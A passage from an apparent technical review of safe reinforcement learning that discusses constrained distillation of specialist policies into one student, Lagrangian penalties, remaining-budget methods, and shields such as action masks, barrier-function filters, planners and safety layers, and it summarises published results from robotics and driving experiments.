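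In the simplest environment, students with a fixed or steadily fading pull were as safe as those whose pull was tied to the multiplier, although they took longer to learn the task. Safety early in training depended more on whether the student or the guide acted. In the full method, the student begins each episode and the guide takes over after the first unsafe step. A student that acted alone throughout ended with a similar, safe policy but exceeded the budget early in training. Training was safe when the guide collected all the data, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and successful. A team distilling in simulation can usually tolerate unsafe training episodes, so it could let the student act alone.

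The second method, SPACE, comes from a different group: Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*. It learns from a teacher that may have met a different budget, or none. Each update has three steps:

1. Change the policy a little to increase reward.
2. If the result is too far from the teacher, move it to the nearest policy within an allowed distance.
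3. If the result is over the cost limit, move it to the nearest policy within the limit.

The limit on the student's divergence from its teacher starts small. If cost rises or reward falls from one round to the next, this limit grows by v(J_C − d)², where J_C is the policy's cost, d is its cost limit and v is a constant. With v = 0.01, a policy 5 units over its cost limit is allowed an extra 0.25 of divergence, so an unsafe student can move further from its teacher. Doing the cost step last gives the cost limit priority when it conflicts with the divergence limit, but only approximately, because the algorithm uses linear estimates of both.

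Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five tasks: collecting objects, running in a circle, controlling traffic lights, merging traffic and racing a car with at most five uses of the brakes. The racing teacher had learned from a human player and drove badly. In the main comparison, which covered the two traffic tasks and the race, SPACE was the only method to meet every cost limit. They report that, averaged over the tasks, SPACE earned 40 per cent more reward than competing methods and had a tenth as many violations. In the two simpler tasks, SPACE met the limit both with teachers whose cost was near zero and with teachers well over the limit.

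Most of the competing methods added imitation to the reward with a weight that was either constant or meant to fade. These methods often exceeded the cost limit or learned slowly. The comparison may be a little unfair to the methods with a fading weight, because it is unclear how far the weight faded. The published rule raises the weight to a power between 0 and 1 after each round, which leaves a weight of 1 unchanged, and the researchers report a starting weight of 1 for their experiments.

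A merged student could use either response, depending on the task. If specialist i is within budget and behaves well in the states the student reaches, a stronger pull towards it should reduce violations. If the specialist is over budget or unreliable in those states, a stronger pull works against the cost penalty. Running the specialist from states recorded in the student's episodes, as suggested earlier, would show which case applies.

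### Adding the penalty gradually

The closest published relative of constrained distillation is a method for robot arms by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*. They start from a finished diffusion policy, the same kind of network that CDCP uses, and look for the closest policy that meets several limits on cost. The closeness measure is the student-first KL divergence. Their solution has the same form as in the single-decision example:

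π*(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp( −Σ_k λ_k c_k(s,a) )

where μ is the original policy and each c_k is a different kind of cost. The student learns to reproduce π* on its own episodes, without rewards or human demonstrations. The costs cover hazards such as poking an object with the gripper, or approaching it from the wrong angle.

PACT differs from constrained distillation in three ways. It starts from one policy instead of several specialists. Its multipliers are fixed in advance, so the terms λ_k d_k are constants and the limits d_k don't affect training. Its formula also uses only the immediate cost of an action, whereas the exact solution over many steps would include the action's effect on future costs. The method therefore suits hazards that depend on the current movement better than mistakes that cause trouble much later.

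It helps to introduce the penalty in stages. When Wu and colleagues imposed the full penalty at once in their experiments, the robot soon reached unfamiliar states and lost much of its ability to do the task. Training included no task reward, so it could not restore that ability. Multipliers that were too large had the same effect. PACT therefore divides the penalty into small increments and, after each one, treats the latest student as the new starting policy. The theory limits how far the policy can move in one increment. The primal-dual algorithm has a similar safeguard if its multipliers start at 0 and its step size is small.

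The source of the training data also mattered. This table averages results from four simulated two-armed tasks, all starting from the same policy. A run counts as safe if it satisfies every safety requirement.

| Training | Successful runs (%) | Safe runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 36 |
| Penalised targets, expert's episodes | 68 | 40 |
| Penalised targets, original policy's own episodes | 72 | 43 |
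| Penalised targets, episodes guided by the penalised policy | 73 | 46 |
| Imitation of those guided episodes | 73 | 63 |
| PACT, new student episodes in each round | 86 | 71 |

Penalised targets improved safety by only 4 to 10 percentage points with recorded episodes, but by 35 points when each new student generated fresh data. This agrees with the theory of imitation, in which a penalty on old data can't correct mistakes in states that only the changed student reaches. In block stacking, however, imitating the guided episodes was safer than PACT, with 59 per cent safe runs against 48, though it had fewer successes.

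Even PACT left many unsafe runs. Averaged over seven tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 32–41 per cent to 41–65 per cent across four starting policies. For one starting policy, the final share ranged from 21 per cent on one task to 89 per cent on another. Adaptive multipliers could have kept raising the penalty on the worst tasks, although the collapse under large penalties suggests a limit to this approach.

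Success and safety improved together in these tasks, partly because the same errors harm both. For example, a gripper that pokes a bottle also fails to lift it. But a constrained specialist at its cost budget has already used its permitted risk to gain reward, so reducing the cost of a student distilled from it will often reduce the student's reward too.

### Tracking the remaining budget

A method called Sauté avoids multipliers by giving the agent a running account of its budget. The account z starts at d and falls by the cost of each step:

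z_0 = d, z_{t+1} = z_t − C(s_t, a_t)

The agent receives its ordinary reward while z is at least 0, and a large penalty −n instead once z falls below 0. It sees z along with the state, so it can take more risks early in an episode and become careful when little budget is left. As n grows, the best policy stops exceeding the budget in any episode, provided that some policy can stay within it.

This is stricter than a budget on expected cost. In the earlier route example, an agent whose cost is limited only on average takes each route half the time, for a return of 70. An agent with a remaining-budget account can never take the fast route, which costs 40 against a budget of 25, so its return is 40. Copying specialists that randomise between the routes would break this rule, so the team would have to train the specialists with the account as well.

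Recent work on language models also uses the account in distillation, but to limit the student's distance from its teacher. In *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation*, a student earns reward for correct answers to mathematics problems as long as its accumulated KL divergence from the teacher stays below a threshold. Showing the student its remaining allowance would require running the large teacher during every conversation, which would defeat the purpose of distillation. The method leaves the allowance out because the student sees all the text so far. That text determines the accumulated divergence, so in principle the student already has the information it needs.

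A robot policy that sees only the current camera image doesn't have this information. It would need memory or an explicit record of it, as well as a cost sensor that works after deployment. The ordinary multiplier method needs cost measurements only during training.

A second design problem is that a flat penalty doesn't guide a student that always exceeds the cost limit. If every response gets −n, exceeding the limit by slightly less doesn't improve the reward. *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* therefore adds the student's current divergence to the penalty, so that responses further from the teacher get a larger penalty. For constraint cost, the penalty could similarly include the amount by which the student exceeds the limit.

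In a later paper, *The Weakest Link*, the same group (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) objects that a limit on average divergence lets a student make one serious error and compensate with many predictable words. They tighten the rule by defining each token's cost as the negative logarithm of the probability the teacher gives it, and requiring the running average cost to stay below a limit at every point in the response.

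This rule stops later text from offsetting an error, but earlier text still can. With a limit of log 2, or 0.69, and nine earlier tokens with zero cost, the tenth token can have a cost of 6.9, which corresponds to a teacher probability of about 1 in 1,000. After 99 zero-cost tokens, the next can have a cost of 69, which is no limit in practice. For a robot, a limit on each step or on the highest cost would more directly prevent single severe accidents.

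Zimmer and colleagues tested their method in three mathematics set-ups, two of which used the same teacher and student models. In one set-up, a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on reward alone got 34.8 per cent of final answers right and kept within the running limit on 29 per cent of responses. With their method, it got 34.9 per cent right and kept within the limit on 81 per cent. A fixed penalty on divergence came fairly close, with 32.9 per cent right and 78 per cent within the limit. But the best fixed weight varied between settings, and on another test set a weight a tenth as large left no response within the limit.

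Compliance was almost perfect during training but fell to about 80 per cent on the test problems. Training to a stricter limit didn't reliably help. On one test set, students trained to the limit used in the test met it on 60 per cent of responses, while students trained to a looser limit met it on 84 per cent. An almost-sure guarantee applies to the best policy for the training problem. Training may not find that policy, and the student may later face a different problem.

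### Delay, noise and rare costs

The multiplier rises only after the student has exceeded its budget. If the student stays 5 over budget and the step size is 0.05, the multiplier takes eight rounds to rise from 0 to the 2 that the task needs. A larger step can overshoot. With a step size of 0.5 and a budget of 25, a cost of 30 raises the multiplier from 0 to 2.5 in one round. If the cost then falls to 18, the next update subtracts 3.5, which returns the multiplier to its minimum of 0, and the cost can climb back to 30. Training may therefore end with a policy that is over budget, as it may with Lagrangian specialists.

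Zimmer and colleagues say they avoid multipliers partly because multipliers are unstable and too computationally demanding for large language models. Their experiments don't test this claim, because they compare the method with fixed penalty weights, not with adaptive multipliers. The added computation is easier to see. With ten tasks, 50 episodes per task in each round and 500 rounds, constrained distillation needs 250,000 student episodes, while distillation from recorded data needs none.

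The team also has to measure cost throughout those episodes. Wu and colleagues calculated it from the exact positions of objects in the simulator, and for real robots they estimated those positions with a separate vision system. Their finished policy doesn't need the exact positions or the vision system, but errors in the cost measurements affect what it learns.

Rare accidents are especially hard to control with a Lagrangian penalty. Suppose a task allows accidents in 1 per cent of episodes and the student has them in 2 per cent. A batch of 50 episodes contains no accident 36 per cent of the time, and the algorithm then lowers the multiplier even though the student has twice the allowed accident rate. These errors partly cancel over many rounds, but the student also learns little from a batch with one accident or none. Averaging over several batches gives a steadier estimate of the accident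 rate but makes the multiplier respond more slowly. Penalising near misses would provide more frequent information, as long as near misses predict accidents.

Even a multiplier that settles perfectly controls only the average cost, and it can't stop a particular action.

### Penalise the student, tighten the specialists or fine-tune later?

A team can also train the specialists under lower budgets, which leaves a larger margin, or distill as usual and then fine-tune the merged student with constrained reinforcement learning.

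| | Tighter specialist budgets | Constrained distillation | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student episodes with cost measurements | For testing only | Throughout distillation | Throughout fine-tuning |
| Task rewards | To retrain specialists | Not needed | Usually needed |
| Response to excess cost | Retrain and distil again | Adjust a multiplier each round | Adjust a multiplier each round |
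| Behaviour the student stays close to | More cautious specialists | The specialists | Usually the merged student |

Tighter budgets suit a team that can't measure cost while the student trains. They reduce reward even on tasks where the student copies well, and they can't resolve conflicts between specialists whose actions a task-blind student has to average. Multipliers make the student more cautious only on tasks where the measured cost is too high. The two are also easy to combine. Multipliers steer the student towards a cost exactly at the budget, so a small error puts it over. Using a budget of 24 instead of 25 in the multiplier update gives some margin without retraining any specialist.

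A team can apply fine-tuning to a student it already has. PACT, for example, does this without task rewards. But a method that keeps the policy close to the original student also preserves that student's mistakes. If the merged student has lost the ability to steer around an obstacle, the nearest safe policy may be one that stops in front of it. In constrained distillation, the specialist is still available to demonstrate the detour.

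The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Wu and colleagues improved both safety and success. In the SaGui experiments, Yang and colleagues found little benefit from starting constrained training with a policy that had already learned to explore safely. This clearly helped in only one case, in the simplest environment, and sometimes made the final policy worse. But those policies had to learn a new goal, which is harder than correcting a student that can already do its tasks.

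Fine-tuning should still include every task. Training only on the task that went over budget changes the shared network, which can raise cost on tasks that were within budget. A task's multiplier can't adjust to that increase if the student no longer performs the task.

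## Does the student need a shield, and when?

Unlike a Lagrangian penalty, a shield can block or change an action before the agent takes it. Whether a merged student needs a shield depends on the kind of limit. A budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode leaves room for mistakes, and a safety margin or a multiplier may be enough to meet it. If even one collision is unacceptable, copying the specialists accurately is not enough, and the student needs a shield whenever it acts. A student may also need one if its specialists stayed within budget only because a shield corrected their actions.

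### Masks, filters and planners

If the agent chooses from a list of actions, a shield can delete the unsafe ones and rescale the remaining probabilities:

π̃(a|s) = π(a|s) m(s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s) m(s,b)

Here the mask m(s,a) is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a blocked one. Suppose a policy accelerates with probability 0.6, brakes with 0.3 and steers away with 0.1. If the mask blocks accelerating, the probabilities become 0.75 for braking and 0.25 for steering away.

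The difficult part is working out which actions to block. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, built a mask for a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. While a snake moves along a corridor, the program calculates, for each direction available at the next crossing, the lowest collision probability the snake could achieve over the next 15 moves. It blocks directions whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01, but always allows the safest. The calculation needs a map, the positions of both snakes and a probability model of the opponent's choices. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead, although looking 17 moves ahead never took more than a second in their tests.

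A mask that rules out a hazard completely can work with less information, because it requires knowing which transitions between states are possible but not how likely they are. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the agent sees only part of its surroundings, so the program that computes the mask tracks every state the agent could be in. It allows an action only if the agent will still be able to avoid every hazard and reach its goal, whichever of those states is the true one. The guarantee fails if the model leaves out a transition that can happen.

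Velocities and steering angles are continuous, so there is no list of actions to mask. A control barrier function filter instead changes the proposed action as little as possible. It uses a function h(q) that is positive when the robot's position q is safe, zero at the edge of a hazard and negative inside it. For example, h could be the distance between the robot's body and the nearest obstacle. The filter solves

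minimise ‖v − v_policy‖² subject to ∇h(q)·v ≥ −α h(q)

where v_policy is the velocity that the policy proposes. The left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes, so the robot has to approach a hazard more slowly as it gets closer. With a single constraint, the solution is

v_safe = v_policy + max(0, −α h − ∇h·v_policy) ∇h / ‖∇h‖²

Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and α is 1 per second, so it may approach the wall at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes moving at 1 metre per second towards the wall and 0.3 along it, the filter halves the speed towards the wall and doesn't change the speed along it.

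The filter needs the positions of the obstacles and a model of how the robot responds to commands. The formula above assumes that the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025, a different group from those behind SaGui and SPACE) uses this filter in simulations that advance in short time steps, and proves that h can fall below zero only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

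A third option is to replace the network's output layer with a planner. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, did this for simulated driving. The network supplies targets and weights, and the planner solves a problem of the form

minimise Σ_k κ_k [ ℓ_k(x_k, u_k) + Σ_j s_kj ]

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), g_j(x_k) ≤ s_kj and s_kj ≥ 0

Here x_k is the vehicle's planned state at step k, u_k is the planned acceleration and steering, and f is a model of the vehicle's motion. ℓ_k measures the distance from the network's targets, κ_k is the weight on step k, and g_j is positive when the plan breaks constraint j. The vehicle carries out only the first planned control, then the planner replans from the new state.

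The slack variables s_kj make the constraints soft. The plan can violate a constraint by incurring a penalty, so the problem still has a solution when a collision is unavoidable. The planner needs the motion model, the road edges and a prediction of how other vehicles will move. The network can train with the planner in place because one can calculate how the plan changes with the network's outputs.

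### When only the specialists had a shield

If a team trains and tests each specialist behind a shield, the measured cost reflects the network and the shield together. A student that copies the network's probabilities learns the actions the network proposes but not the shield's corrections. In the masking example, the student would accelerate 60 per cent of the time in a state where the shielded specialist never does.

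CBF-RL gives an idea of how much difference this can make. It trained policies to steer a simulated robot to a goal across a flat area with randomly placed obstacles, using the filter, a safety penalty, both or neither. The penalty grew with how far a proposed action broke the filter's condition and how much the filter had to change the action. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

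| Training | Success with the filter running (%) | Success without the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9 |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |

The policy trained with only the filter performed very well with the filter on, but with it off did worse than the policy trained with neither, which had lost reward for its collisions during training. Without the filter, a student that copied the filter-only policy's proposals perfectly would also succeed in only 38.7 per cent of layouts.

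Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence. Without the filter, the difference between 92.7 and 91.9 per cent could easily be chance, so the penalty alone may account for nearly all the improvement. The combination did better when the researchers trained with random disturbances to the robot's motion, at 91.7 against 87.6 per cent. Even so, the best policy failed in about 7 per cent of layouts without the filter and 1 per cent with it.

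The student could instead copy the actions that the specialist carried out. Its target in the masking example would then be 0 for accelerating, 0.75 for braking and 0.25 for steering away. If the student still accelerates with probability 0.01 and otherwise matches the target, the teacher-first KL divergence is only about 0.01, but the student-first divergence is infinite. To use the student-first divergence in practice, an implementation would have to give blocked actions a tiny target probability instead of zero.

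A student that copies executed actions learns the shield's corrections only in states that the specialist visits. A good shield keeps the specialist away from dangerous states, so the recordings contain no examples of getting out of them. If the shielded specialist never comes within half a metre of a wall, its data contain no examples of what a student should do after drifting to 20 centimetres. This is the same problem as with the student in the left lane, and a more effective shield makes it worse.

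If the specialist and its shield are still available, a team can use them to label states that the student reaches. This helps, but the specialist's network wasn't trained on those states either, so the actions it proposes there may be poor. A mask may also find no safe action. The barrier filter works better because its condition requires h to increase when h is negative, so the corrected action leads out of the hazard.

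Another drawback of using the filter as a teacher is that its corrections lie exactly on the limit, because it changes each action as little as possible. If the limit is 0.5 metres per second and the student errs equally often in each direction, it will be too fast half the time. A team could produce the labels with a stricter filter. With α at 0.8, for instance, the labelled speed would be 0.4 metres per second, leaving a margin of 0.1 for the student's errors.

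### Can an agent learn to do without its shield?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to avoid collisions because they reduce its reward. A mask prevents the collisions, so the agent never receives that feedback and may keep preferring the blocked actions. Könighofer and colleagues tried to restore the feedback by subtracting 100 points for every action the mask blocked. They then played 1,000 games with each finished policy, both with and without a mask. These results are for an agent rewarded for making its opponent crash, which required taking risks.

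| Training | Wins without a mask | Wins with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 870 | 913 |
| Mask, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Mask with feedback, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Mask with feedback, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, because a snake can lose without colliding if its opponent eats all its apples first. Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions at regular intervals during training, with the mask switched off. For this agent, the policies trained with a mask collided more often than the policy trained without one, even when they received feedback about blocked actions. A more cautious agent also learned to avoid collisions best when trained without a mask, although feedback from a strict mask reduced its collisions considerably.

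Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the feedback was hard to learn from because a blocked action might lead to a collision only several moves later. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs one after training. With the mask active, none of the four policies collided, and they all won about equally often.

Carr and colleagues had better results when they removed the shield gradually. Their agents trained for 5,000 episodes on each of six small grid tasks. In two versions, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes, after which the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it with a steadily falling probability. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one per episode. In this study, a violation means entering a forbidden state rather than exceeding an expected-cost budget.

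| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was removed all at once, almost half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes contained a violation. Removing it gradually prevented nearly all of these violations. But the agents kept learning after the shield was gone, and they lost reward when they entered a forbidden state. A student with fixed parameters could not learn from such penalties. The experiment therefore supports removing the shield gradually during training, but not switching it off for a finished student.

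Unlike a reinforcement learner, a distilled student doesn't need to collide to find out that a proposal was wrong, because the loss compares the proposal with the specialist's label even when the shield overrides it. If the labels include the shield's corrections, the student can do without the collision feedback that the shield removes. The student may still lack labels for states that the shield kept it from reaching.

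### Protecting the student while it learns

SafeDAgger, a method by Zhang and Cho, makes DAgger less risky on a real robot by giving the expert control whenever the student reaches an unsafe state. Only the states where the expert intervened go into the training data.

Pua and Khadiv adapted this idea for their four-legged robot. The expert takes over if the robot's body is less than 15 centimetres from the ground, tilts by more than 25 degrees or has a joint outside its permitted range. It keeps control for at least two seconds, long enough to restore a steady walk, and the program records its actions. The expert also acts for one second at the end of each episode, because a student that stands still would never trigger the safety check. Pua and Khadiv report that the robot failed far less often during training than with a version of DAgger without this protection, and that the final policy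 withstood pushes better.

With a constrained specialist, this procedure would collect examples of recovery, which are rare in the specialist's own episodes. It would work only if the specialist could recover, and it would miss errors that don't trigger the check. For example, a robot that walks upright through a hazardous area may go over its cost budget without tilting by 25 degrees.

A shield also affects the measured cost, which becomes that of the student and the shield together. If the team uses Lagrange multipliers, they can therefore fall to zero while the student keeps proposing dangerous actions. This is acceptable if the same shield will operate after deployment. If it won't, the team could count each correction as a cost, much as in CBF-RL, and regularly test the student in simulation without the shield.

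Gradually removing the shield would fit well with distillation. At first, the shield could correct every unsafe proposal. Later, it could let a growing share of them through in simulation, while the shielded specialist labels the resulting states. The student would then train on the dangerous states that were missing from the specialist's recordings. Nobody appears to have tested this with constrained specialists.

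### A planner built into the student

Hartmann and Naghizadeh provide the closest comparison of distilled students with and without built-in constraints. They trained two driving policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulation. The smaller network trained for 1.1 billion steps and the larger one for 7.9 billion, on road maps from CARLA and nuPlan. The reward penalized collisions and leaving the road, but there was no cost budget.

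Each teacher then served as the model for three kinds of student. All of them kept the teacher's network except for its output layer:

- **Plain student.** An ordinary layer outputs acceleration and steering speed.
- **Student with an unconstrained planner.** The planner limits acceleration and steering speed but has no constraints on where the vehicle goes.
- **Student with a constrained planner.** The planner also has constraints for the road edges and the four nearest vehicles.

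The planner looks one second ahead in ten steps. It models the road edges as straight lines and the area to avoid around each nearby vehicle as an ellipse. It assumes other vehicles keep their current speed and direction.

The students trained with DAgger on CARLA maps. The teacher drove all the vehicles for the first 4 million labels, and the students drove all of them by 12 million. The loss was the squared difference between the teacher's and the student's acceleration and steering speed. Hartmann and Naghizadeh repeated this nine times for each kind of student and saved the version of each with the fewest failures on a separate set of CARLA scenes.

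They then tested the students on 1,000 CARLA scenes, 3,645 nuPlan scenes and 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which neither the teachers nor the students had trained on. The failure rate in this table is the collision rate plus the rate of leaving the road. The students' figures are averages over the nine runs.

| Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.298 |
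| Plain student | 0.226 | 0.205 | 0.299 |
| Unconstrained planner | 0.224 | 0.220 | 0.280 |
| Constrained planner | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| Large teacher | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Plain student | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Unconstrained planner | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.059 |
| Constrained planner | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

Distillation can add failures even when the student generates much of its own training data. On nuPlan, the small plain student had a failure rate of 0.205, with a standard error of 0.006, compared with 0.181 for its teacher. Part of the reason may be that the student trained only on CARLA maps, while the teacher trained on both CARLA and nuPlan maps. On CARLA, the student failed less often than its teacher.

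The small student trained with constraints failed less often than the unconstrained student on all three sets of scenes. This comparison is the fairest measure of what the constraints contribute, because the two students differ mainly in those constraints. On CARLA, the constrained student's failure rate was 0.180, compared with 0.226 for the unconstrained student and 0.245 for the teacher. On nuPlan, the constraints only offset the failures that distillation had added, so the constrained student matched its teacher's failure rate.

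The large teacher already drove well, and the constraints made no clear difference to it on CARLA. They helped more on the unfamiliar Waymo roads, where the failure rate fell from 0.059 to 0.046, mostly because the vehicle left the road less often. The constraints used exact map data, so they remained correct where the network had no experience. A vehicle that had to detect the road edges with its own sensors might benefit less.

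These constraints do not guarantee safety. The small constrained student still had a failure rate of 0.180 on CARLA, partly because the planner can use slack to violate any constraint. The planner's predictions also fail when another driver brakes or turns, and its ellipses only approximately cover crossing vehicles.

A plan keeps to a constraint whenever possible if the penalty on slack is higher than that constraint's Lagrange multiplier within the planning problem. In an early version, the penalty was fixed at 100 while the network could choose the weights on its other goals. During training these weights grew to a total of about 825 per planned step, which made the penalty for breaking a constraint relatively small. Hartmann and Naghizadeh solved this by fixing the sum of the weights and setting the penalty to match.

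Adding the constraints only after training raised the failure rate in single runs on 250 CARLA scenes. A large student with an unconstrained planner had a failure rate of 0.045. Adding the road-edge constraints at test time raised it to 0.135, and adding the constraints for other vehicles as well raised it to 0.307. A student trained with the final version of the constraints had a rate of 0.050. The network had probably learned targets that suited an unconstrained planner, and those targets no longer worked when the planner couldn't follow them.

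The study had one teacher of each of two sizes, and each student learned from only one teacher. The results therefore show how constraints affect distillation from these two teachers, but not what happens when one student combines several. Each training label also took eight to ten times as much computation with the constrained planner as it did for the plain student. Even so, distilling a large constrained student took at most 3.3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 11.4 hours to train its teacher.

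### Adding a safety layer at deployment

A shield used after deployment can protect a student no matter how badly the student copied its specialists, as long as the shield's model is correct. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) tested this with robot foundation models, which are single policies for many tasks and robots. Like a merged student, these policies learn by imitation and have no explicit constraints.

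Their safety layer, ATACOM, turns each action a from the policy into

a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s) a

The matrix B(s) redirects the action so that it doesn't break a constraint. a_drift compensates for motion that would happen even if the policy did nothing, and a_err pushes the robot back after a disturbance causes a violation. The layer needs the robot's current state, a model of how actions change that state, and a smooth function for each constraint. It recalculates the correction 60 times a second, while the policy chooses actions only 15 times a second.

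In one set of tests, a robot arm had to put fruit, balls and other objects in a box. Its policy, π0, had trained on about 300 demonstrations of these tasks. Without the safety layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. Tölle and colleagues report that every run with the layer was safe. The layer slightly reduced the success rate on two of the three tasks and increased it on the easiest, where avoiding the table led to a better grip. It raised the average time of successful runs from 23 to 25 seconds overall, and from 23 to 30 seconds on the task with a ball next to an obstacle.

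In a second set of tests, a robot arm played air hockey using Octo, a policy trained on safe demonstrations. Without the layer, it still violated the constraints heavily. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier short paper on the same task, violations on a physical robot increased as the policy trained longer on the safe demonstrations, while the version with the layer stayed within its limits.

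These results and the Snake results suggest that a shield can work well with a policy that has never trained with it, but the driving study suggests otherwise. Because adding a shield may make the student perform worse, a team has to test the two together on every task. If performance drops, training the student with the shield in place may restore it, as it did for the driving students.

A merged student's shield must also apply the right constraints for each task. Walls and joint limits are the same on every task, so one shield can enforce them throughout. Where the hazards differ, the shield needs the task label as an input, even if the student doesn't. In the fork example, a mask without the label would have to block both turns or neither. With the label, it could block the turn that incurs a cost on each task, and even a task-blind student would then have a cost of 0 on both.

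### Limits of a shield

Blocking individual actions doesn't enforce a budget for a whole episode. Suppose the budget is 0.1, each collision has a cost of 1, and a mask allows any action with an immediate collision risk of up to 1 per cent. Over 100 decisions, the expected cost could reach 1, ten times the budget. To enforce the budget, the shield has to track how much of it remains, as Sauté does, and block any action whose cost, plus the unavoidable costs that follow, would exceed that amount.

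A shield can also block risks that the budget allows. In the earlier single-decision example, the specialist stays within budget by taking the risky action a quarter of the time, and earns 0.25 on average. A shield that always blocks the risky action reduces both the cost and the reward to 0. In Snake, training with the stricter threshold of 0.01 gave slightly less reward than training with 0.5. This was because the mask kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small risk, and the opponent could finish first.

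A shield gives no protection against hazards that are missing from its model. ATACOM can keep a robot arm away from a box, but it will let the arm tip over a full cup unless someone has added a constraint to keep the cup upright. In the pick-and-place tests, the researchers marked the obstacles by hand and used several depth cameras to locate them. A robot working alone in an unfamiliar kitchen would have less reliable information about obstacles.

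A shield does not provide the skill to complete a task either. Carr and colleagues tested an agent that acted at random in a task that required it to reach an exit without meeting another robot. It reached the exit about 1 per cent of the time without a shield and 8 per cent with one. A merged student that has lost one of its specialists' skills may likewise stay safe without completing the task, so the team should measure both reward and how often the shield intervenes.
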